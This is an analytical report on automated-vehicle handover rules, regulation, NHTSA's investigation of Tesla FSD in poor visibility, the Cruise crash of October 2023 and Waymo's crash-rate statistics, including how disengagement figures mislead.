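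In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested whether watching the road is enough for a supervising driver to prevent a crash. On a test track, 76 people supervised a highly reliable car until it drove towards a stationary object, such as a dummy car, without braking. Twenty-one of them (28%) crashed even though they were looking at the object. Many had evidently expected the car to deal with it, and a camera that tracks the driver's gaze would not have detected that expectation.

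In bad weather a Level 2 driver also has to know what the system can't do. Neumeister and Pape reviewed owner's manuals from three carmakers. The manuals listed heavy rain, heavy snow, thick fog, strong light and a dirty or icy windscreen as conditions that could impair the systems, but they didn't help a driver decide when rain has become "heavy". The cars the researchers tested also differed widely in their displays and warning sounds, so somebody who changes cars may not recognise a warning at first.

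*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets approval rules for Level 2 systems, which it calls driver control assistance systems. The system must check that the driver is engaged and warn her if she isn't. Some countries outside Europe, such as Japan, also apply UNECE's vehicle regulations, but the United States has no equivalent federal standard. In 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partial-automation systems, including how they monitored drivers, and found 11 poor and only one acceptable.

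### Level 3 and the ten-second transition

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is the main international rule for Level 3. It covers automated lane-keeping on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier separating oncoming traffic. The first version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h. The regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations.

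The system must recognise every situation in which it needs the human to drive. For a known event, such as the end of the motorway, it must warn the driver early enough that it can stop before the event if nobody takes over. The regulation classes bad weather, missing lane markings and roadworks as unplanned events, and the system must issue a transition demand as soon as it detects one.

If the driver doesn't respond, the system performs a minimal risk manoeuvre. In normal circumstances it can't begin this until at least ten seconds after the warning, and it should brake no harder than 4 m/s². At a constant 130 km/h until the braking starts, the sequence looks like this:

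| Time after the warning | What the system does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Warns the driver and keeps driving | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | Makes the warning more insistent | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Starts to brake, with hazard lights on | 361 m |
| 19 s | Stops | 524 m |

Ten seconds is longer than most takeover times in experiments, but shorter than the slowest and far shorter than the 35 to 40 seconds that drivers needed to steady their steering. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 m through fog in that time, using sensors that have just proved inadequate. The system may slow the car during the transition, and probably has to. On a wet road at that speed, a car that brakes half a second after detecting an obstacle needs about 150 m to stop. If its sensors reach only 50 m, it has to slow to about 70 km/h to be able to stop within that distance.

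UNECE addresses this by requiring the system to check its sensors' range continuously and to limit its speed to suit that range and the weather. The car may still enter a sharp-edged fog bank before the self-check detects the loss of range. The system may start its minimal risk manoeuvre immediately only if there is a severe failure. If a collision is imminent, it must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver.

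The regulation also requires the system to check that the driver is ready to take over. The system must issue a transition demand if she unbuckles her seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. In every 30 seconds, it must also detect at least two signs that she is available, such as a blink, a deliberate head movement or an input to the controls. If it doesn't, it gives a separate warning for up to 15 seconds before the transition demand. A driver who loses consciousness could therefore travel for about 55 seconds, or almost 2 km at 130 km/h, before the car begins to stop.

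A driver who blinks and moves her head is awake but may not understand the traffic. The rules for the handover are stricter. The system must confirm that the driver is attentive before it accepts her hands on the wheel as a response to the warning. It can do this by checking, for example, that she is looking mainly at the road ahead. When the warning starts, the system must also switch off any film or game on the car's screen, though it can't switch off her phone.

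Manufacturers avoid many takeovers in bad weather by preventing the system from starting in it. Mercedes-Benz fitted its Level 3 cars with a sensor in the wheel arch that detects a wet road. Under the handover rule, this amounts to assuming the human is the safer driver whenever it rains hard. That may well be right for a particular system, but a manufacturer that excludes rain collects little evidence of how its system would compare with a human driver in those conditions.

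### The rules in late 2026

In June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They cover far more than motorway lane-keeping, but the new UN regulation, number 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified its members of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object, and the draft will fail if more than a fifth do. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that a UNECE official expects the regulation to enter into force in January 2027.

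A parallel text exists for countries, such as the United States, that belong to a different treaty. Each of these countries decides through its own procedures whether to adopt all or part of it, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The vote in June therefore created no new duties for American manufacturers.

The draft requires a system to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). This is stricter than a comparison with average crash rates, which include drunk and distracted drivers. A careful driver would also slow down in fog. But a regulator can't easily test the requirement. The new rules rely more on manufacturers' safety management, their safety arguments and monitoring in service than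 on strict pass/fail tests, according to a UN meeting report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Regulators will therefore depend largely on the manufacturer for the system's side of the handover rule.

The drafters were still amending the fallback requirements between April and June. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists a December 2025 proposal by Germany and the United Kingdom to let an automated system fall back to assisted driving, in which the driver supervises a Level 2 system instead of steering by hand. This would avoid the unsteady first seconds of manual steering, but a driver who has just put down a phone would have to start supervising at once and notice mistakes that even attentive people missed on the test track.

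China has gone further, with a mandatory standard for Level 3 and 4 systems. The standard was published on 30 July 2026 and applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A Level 3 system must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre if the user fails to take over, and it must be able to change lanes while doing so. The European Union already has approval rules for fully automated vehicles, which exempt them from monitoring a driver's availability because they have no driver.

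### Level 4 services and remote staff

A robotaxi can't hand control to its passengers, but it can slow down, pull over or ask remote staff for help. The company can also suspend the service, which is in effect a handover before the trip begins. Would-be passengers may then drive themselves, wait or stay at home. This handover adds almost no risk because nobody has to take control of a moving car. However, suspension comes too late for cars already on the road, such as the Waymo that got stuck in Atlanta before the company's flood restrictions took effect.

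Companies use two kinds of remote help. In remote assistance, the system keeps driving while a person answers a question, such as whether a lane is closed, or suggests a path. In remote driving, a person steers over a video link. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, a car at 50 km/h moves about 4 m before the remote driver sees a hazard and can begin to react. Remote driving is suitable for moving a stuck car at walking pace but not for avoiding a pedestrian. Remote assistance is also too slow for a sudden danger, and the system doesn't send a request about a pedestrian it hasn't detected.

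The amount of remote help that automated vehicles need varies with conditions. In 2023 Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of the robotaxi company Cruise, said that its cars were receiving remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars that each need help for two minutes every two hours. About 17 people can answer the requests if they arrive evenly. If a storm makes every car ask for help every ten minutes, the company needs 200 people at once.

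Something similar happened to Waymo in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across a large part of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm this. So many requests arrived together that answers were delayed and cars stood still at junctions. Each request was a reasonable precaution, but the company had not planned for so many at the same time. Bad weather can have the same effect because it also affects a whole fleet at once.

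### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Stopping as a last resort is safe only if the vehicle understands its surroundings. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car was travelling at 31 km/h and had only begun to brake when it ran over her, and it stopped with her underneath.

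Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The system was programmed to pull over after a side impact so that the car would not block traffic. The car set off again and dragged the woman about 6 m, at up to 12 km/h, causing severe injuries.

The car's cameras had recorded enough to show that it should stay where it was. A wide-angle side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The system briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The car started the manoeuvre because of a wrong diagnosis and could have driven up to 30 m. It stopped sooner because one wheel was spinning against her leg, and the software wrongly diagnosed the unusual wheel speed as a fault.

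Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised that some kind of collision had happened and would not have driven on without checking. The handover rule played no part, because there was no driver and the danger arose within seconds. The software chose the wrong minimal risk manoeuvre, pulling over instead of stopping in its lane. Pulling over is usually better than blocking a lane after a scrape with another car, but it is much worse if somebody may be under the vehicle. The software should therefore have stayed still unless it had strong evidence that nobody was there. UNECE requires Level 3 systems to respond to a collision as national traffic law demands, for instance by stopping, and then to warn the driver.

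Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would remain stationary after similar collisions. It estimated that, without the change, a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Road tests alone would probably not reveal a problem that rare. California had suspended the company's driverless permits before the recall, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

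### Should a car hand over in an emergency?

Supporters of human fallback argue that people and software make different mistakes. A person can recognise a police officer's gesture or an odd scene that no training image contains, and may see a pedestrian whom the detector has missed. The Tempe crash seems to support this argument, because an attentive operator could probably have prevented it or made it less severe. Stopping can also be dangerous, since a car stopped in a motorway lane in fog may cause a pile-up that a competent driver could have avoided by driving slowly to the next exit.

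The opposing argument goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay on industrial control rooms. Bainbridge argued that designers automate what they can and leave people the hardest tasks, while taking away the practice people need to do them well. Google's self-driving project, later Waymo, reached a similar conclusion from its trials. Around 2013 it filmed employees in cars that occasionally needed them to take over, and found them napping, putting on make-up and using their phones. The company stopped relying on drivers to take over and decided to develop cars that could manage without one.

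Riender Happee of Delft University of Technology, who coordinated an EU-funded project on drivers taking over from automated cars, said in Robohub's *Split-second decisions* (2017) that people had not always performed as required, even in a small number of tests. He said the technology would probably always have to resolve the situation itself if the driver didn't respond. If the car's eye-tracking showed that the driver was not fit to drive, the car could stop in a safety lane instead of handing over control.

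The takeover experiments support the critics when the danger is only seconds away. If a pedestrian steps out two seconds ahead of the car, a driver with the average takeover time of 2.7 seconds will act too late, and a warning may only distract the driver. An attentive operator in Tempe would already have been watching the road, so the crash there is better evidence for constant supervision than for a sudden handover to somebody who is reading.

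Human fallback makes more sense when conditions worsen slowly and the system can still drive safely for as long as the driver needs to take over. Rain that gets heavier gradually can leave a minute or more. On a motorway with fog banks, a car would have to use weather reports or warnings from vehicles ahead to slow down or warn the driver before it reached the fog. If it waited until its own sensors lost their view, the driver would have to take over in the fog, when both she and the system could see least.

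## What crashes and fleet records show

Crashes on public roads reflect how the whole system performed, from the sensor to the person who should have taken over. NHTSA investigates some crashes individually and can find out what a system detected and when it warned the driver. Waymo and outside researchers count crashes over millions of miles, which shows how often people get hurt but rarely shows the cause.

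### The investigation of Tesla's system in poor visibility

NHTSA opened its investigation of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, on 17 October 2024 as PE24031. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four reported crashes that happened after a Tesla with FSD engaged drove into sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly injured someone.

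On 18 March 2026 NHTSA closed this first phase and began an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million cars. By then it had identified nine crashes, including the fatal one. According to the trade publication Just Auto, NHTSA must carry out an engineering analysis before it can pursue a recall. The upgrade is a serious step, but NHTSA has not ruled that the cars are defective and still writes of "concerns" and an "alleged defect".

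The concerns are about how well the system detects that its cameras are impaired. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect impairment from glare or airborne particles, or it warned the driver only immediately before impact, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). NHTSA does not say how long before impact the warnings came, but even two seconds would be too short for an average takeover.

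Tesla introduced this self-check in 2021, when it began to give up radar. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA. Tesla's analysis indicates that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them, if the cars had already had it. The analysis implies that the update would have made no difference to the other six. NHTSA is also concerned about the updated version and is examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

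### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026

One of the 24 requests NHTSA sent Tesla on 2 July 2026 concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Tesla had already submitted the document, although Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reports that NHTSA was demanding it. NHTSA now wants the e-mails, test records and safety assessments behind the document, and an explanation of how it relates to changes in the self-check. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of what a camera-only system can't do. The document is not public, and its title alone is no evidence that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

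NHTSA also requests measurements that outsiders lack, including how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It asks how long the system takes to detect that its view is poor, how long it then takes to warn the driver, and how often the self-check is right. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asks why, and requests any tests of whether drivers still noticed the alert.

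Tesla must also describe any changes it made to reduce needless braking in poor visibility and say whether they caused the system to miss more real hazards. A confidence threshold creates the same trade-off.

NHTSA also asks Tesla whether each of 15 public statements by the company or its chief executive, Elon Musk, is accurate and whether it implies more automation than the system has. In one, Tesla says the system "can drive in whiteout conditions"; in another, Musk says it "can operate in all conditions". J3016 doesn't require either ability, even at Level 5.

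The investigation won't cover ordinary rain or darkness, because NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility excludes conditions that the car can counter with equipment such as wipers and headlights. A finding about glare and fog would therefore not show how well the system detects a pedestrian on an unlit road.

### Tesla's position and the state of the case

Tesla has said, in its manuals and in earlier statements to NHTSA, that the system needs an attentive driver at all times. That makes the driver responsible for noticing poor visibility, as J3016 does for Level 2. But in correspondence during the first phase, NHTSA told Tesla that some of its public statements conflicted with this. NHTSA was also concerned about a function that might encourage drowsy drivers to switch the system on.

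Tesla also says it has solved the glare problem. On an earnings call in April 2025, it described "direct photon-counting", in which the network uses the camera's raw light readings instead of a processed picture. Raw readings can preserve differences in brightness that image processing throws away. They can't recover detail from a saturated pixel or from light that fog has scattered before it reaches the lens. NHTSA has asked Tesla to assess whether the change would have helped in each crash.

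Tesla's answers were originally due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and the driver alerts. By early December 2026, no recall, closure of the case or reply from Tesla had become public. Much of the reply may stay confidential, because Tesla asked NHTSA to keep its entire response confidential in a separate case about its Cybercab robotaxi, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*.

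The count of nine crashes among 3.2 million cars means little without the distance those cars drove in fog and glare with the system on. People also crash in fog, and these documents don't show whether human drivers would have crashed more or less often. NHTSA can decide whether the self-check is defective without this information, but a buyer deciding whether to use the system in fog needs it.

### Waymo's crash rate

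Waymo publishes the distance its robotaxis cover, so it is possible to calculate a crash rate for them. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
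|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 8 | 43 | −82% |

Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. The table includes crashes that other road users caused. The counts in its first three rows were calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

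The human figures come from police records and traffic counts in the same cities, for passenger vehicles on ordinary streets. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It then raises the human injury rate, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would fall to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

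Chance matters more in the rows with few crashes. Seven pedestrian injuries could plausibly come from an underlying average of about 3 to 14. If the human figure of 93 is exact, that range implies a reduction of about 84% to 97%. Deaths are rarer still, and the French technology site Clubic notes in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* that Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

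Even the low end of that range would be a very good result. YOLO11m's miss rates are a poor guide to what Waymo's cars miss at close range. However, the injury figures don't measure perception alone, because a car that drives slowly past parked vans will also injure fewer people.

Robotaxis often drive empty between passengers, which slightly lowers their injury figures because there is nobody inside to hurt, but this can't explain the result for pedestrians.

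Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports another objection. Critics say the comparison mainly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking, because Waymo's cars are new and full of sensors, while the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers. Automatic braking is probably part of the explanation, but it cut pedestrian crashes by only 27% in IIHS's 2022 study. Newer systems may do better, but they would have to do far better to account for a 93% reduction. The critics are still right that the human average is a lower standard than the "competent and careful" driver in the draft UN regulation.

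Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that summary figures like these can serve as public relations and play down unusual failures. The 2023 Cruise crash supports him, because a rare, severe failure can decide whether a company keeps its permit, whatever its average. The NTSB is investigating a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. In Waymo's table, such a crash is one injury among many, but investigators can examine when the car first detected the child and how fast it should have been going.

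### An independent count

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS preprint, used a different method to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. Companies must report scrapes involving their automated vehicles that a human driver would never mention to the police, so the three researchers read the description of each reported crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They accepted any judgment that two of them shared, and discussed the remaining cases. Of 736 crashes on public roads from July 2021 to December 2024, they considered 22% reportable or possibly reportable.

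IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 of these crashes involving Waymo cars without a driver over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human drivers' rate of 4.06. Allowing for chance variation in the 64 crashes, the reduction is roughly 60% to 76%. Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent, very close to Waymo's own figure.

The result depends on which crashes the researchers judged reportable. They included only 17% to 19% of crashes with nobody at the controls, so Waymo must have reported about 350 driverless crashes in total. Counting all of them would give 7 per million miles, a higher rate than for human drivers, but the comparison would be unfair because the human figure leaves out minor scrapes. For the two rates to be equal, the researchers would have to have wrongly excluded about 140 crashes, which seems unlikely.

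The advantage varied between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample was small. Waymo's later figures for Austin, from 21 million miles, show 84% fewer injury crashes, though this is a different measure.

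Robotaxis sometimes brake for hazards that aren't there. If this caused many collisions, other drivers would presumably hit them from behind more often than they hit human-driven cars, but they hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often. Waymo's cars also ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did.

The study is only partly independent of Waymo, because Waymo supplied the mileage and the companies wrote the crash descriptions. Teoh and colleagues warn that reading these descriptions by hand will not be practical as fleets grow.

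### Tesla's robotaxis and the gaps in crash reports

Tesla began carrying paying passengers in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), which concerns the vehicle's compliance with equipment rules, estimates that there are about 1,000 Cybercabs but contains no mileage or crash rate. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed near schools, but lists no crashes. Neither file contains a figure comparable to Waymo's 0.67. Results for Tesla's driver-assistance system are not comparable either, because a human supervises it and prevents some of its crashes.

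Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automation at Level 2 or above, but no national rule requires them to report miles driven, so outside researchers can't calculate crash rates for most of the industry. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily, and not for Cruise or Zoox.

Counts from different years are not comparable because the reporting threshold changed. At first, companies with automated driving systems had to report almost any physical contact, but an amendment in June 2025 raised the threshold closer to the one for police reports. Several companies may also report the same crash, or one company may report it more than once. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records and found 977 separate incidents.

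A larger problem with driver assistance is that some crashes may never enter the records. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Senator Markey's office points out, in a letter about Tesla's safety data, that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to the company. The most serious crashes could therefore be the most likely to be missing from the records. In August 2025 NHTSA opened a separate audit into why Tesla had reported many crashes months late. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

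Crashes that do reach the records can be hard to interpret. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes federal filings so heavily redacted that it is unclear how much the public can learn from them. Witnesses cannot always reliably supply the missing details. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that the driver said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that the system was on.

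### Rain, night and snow

NHTSA's crash reports include the weather and the light, so researchers can count crashes in rain, but they can't calculate a crash rate without knowing how many miles were driven in rain. Suppose 10 of a fleet's 100 crashes happened in rain. If the fleet drove 5% of its miles in rain, it crashed about twice as often per mile in rain as in dry weather. If it drove 20% of its miles in rain, it crashed less than half as often. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode but not by weather, so even with a complete answer, researchers couldn't calculate a crash rate in fog.

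Without mileage data, some researchers compare the circumstances of crashes instead. In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (2024), Abdel-Aty and Ding found that the odds of a crash at dawn or dusk were 5.25 times as high for automated driving systems as for human drivers, although automated vehicles did better in most other situations. Changing light could well confuse a camera, but test fleets driving more at those hours could produce the same result, and the data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

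Waymo's main comparison doesn't divide crashes by weather or light, but its totals can be used to estimate a worst case for the cars at night. Suppose only a quarter of the 93 pedestrian injuries expected from human drivers, about 23, would have happened in the dark. Even if all seven pedestrian injuries involving Waymo's cars happened in the dark, the cars would still have injured about 70% fewer pedestrians at night than human drivers.

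The same argument fails for fog, because so little driving takes place in it. If 1% of the miles were foggy, human drivers would injure perhaps one or two pedestrians in them, and all seven of Waymo's pedestrian injuries could in principle have happened there. A much higher crash rate in fog could also go unnoticed in the overall rate. If Waymo's cars drove 1% of their miles in fog and crashed ten times as often there, they could have 6.1 injury crashes per million miles in fog and 0.61 elsewhere, and still average 0.67.

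The choice of cities limits the evidence further. Phoenix and Los Angeles, both dry for most of the year, account for 59% of the miles. San Francisco is often foggy, so the fleet has probably driven a good deal in fog, but Waymo's table has no data on how thick it was. Waymo also suspends service in some storms, as it did after the floods of 2026, while the human figures include crashes in all weather. This slightly favors Waymo, but it can't explain the overall gap. If people drive 5% of their miles in rain and crash 71% more often in those miles, excluding all rain would lower the human crash rate by only about 3%.

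Snow is almost absent from these figures. Clubic reports that Waymo operates in 15 US cities, but the analysis covers only five, where lasting snow is rare. Waymo has tested its cars in Michigan's Upper Peninsula and upstate New York with human specialists on board, but those tests don't provide a crash rate for driverless cars. Tesla's guide for emergency services lists "moderate" rain, fog and snow among the Cybercab's operating conditions, according to UA.News. That describes what the car is meant to do, and "moderate" is as hard to apply as the "heavy" rain in owner's manuals.

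A fleet of 100 cars could gather good evidence about driving in snow. If snow raises the human injury-crash rate by 75%, as the studies pooled by Qiu and Nixon suggest, the rate goes from 3.77 to about 6.6 per million miles. A fleet that drove 455,000 miles in snow without an injury crash would then have shown, with 95% confidence, that its rate was lower than the human rate in snow. If each car drove 100 miles a day, 100 cars could cover that distance in 46 snowy days. Pedestrian injuries are much rarer, at about 0.34 per million miles in all weather, so the same test for them would take almost 9 million miles.

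### Why disengagements don't measure perception

A disengagement happens when the software hands back control because of a fault, or when a test driver takes over because continuing seems unsafe. Starting in 2015, California required companies testing on its roads to report disengagements every year, and journalists soon began ranking companies by miles driven per disengagement.

The rankings were also statistically misleading. In 2019 the Chinese company Baidu ranked ahead of Waymo, with six disengagements in about 108,000 miles compared with Waymo's 110 in 1.45 million. Six events are too few to tell which system was better, and the two companies didn't drive the same roads.

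Companies also decided for themselves which disengagements to count. In 2018 Apple reported about 70,000 disengagements in roughly 80,000 miles. Partway through that year it began to single out "important" disengagements and listed 28 in about 56,000 miles. Most of that difference came from the narrower definition rather than better driving.

A disengagement count would be a poor measure of perception even if every company defined disengagement the same way. Test drivers also take over for reasons other than perception errors, such as awkward planning, a software crash or an approaching ambulance. They can respond to a pedestrian the system missed only if they notice her in time, which Uber's operator in Tempe did not. If the pedestrian stays on the kerb, the driver may never learn that the system missed her.

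A lower disengagement rate doesn't necessarily mean that a system makes fewer dangerous errors, because the rate also depends on how readily drivers take over. Suppose two systems each drive 100,000 miles. The first makes 10 dangerous perception errors. Its cautious drivers catch them all but also take over 90 times unnecessarily, so it has a disengagement every 1,000 miles. The second makes 20 such errors. Its relaxed drivers catch 15 and take over unnecessarily only five times, so it has a disengagement every 5,000 miles. Tesla's claim of a 25-fold improvement in "critical interventions" has the same weakness, because interventions also depend on how closely owners watch the road and which trips they take.

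Disengagements are more useful if developers estimate what would have happened without them. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Schwall, Daniel and colleagues replayed disengagements in a simulator without the test driver's intervention. Over 6.1 million miles in the Phoenix area, they counted 18 actual collisions and minor contacts, and another 29 in simulation. The simulated count depends on how accurately the simulator predicts the reactions of other road users.
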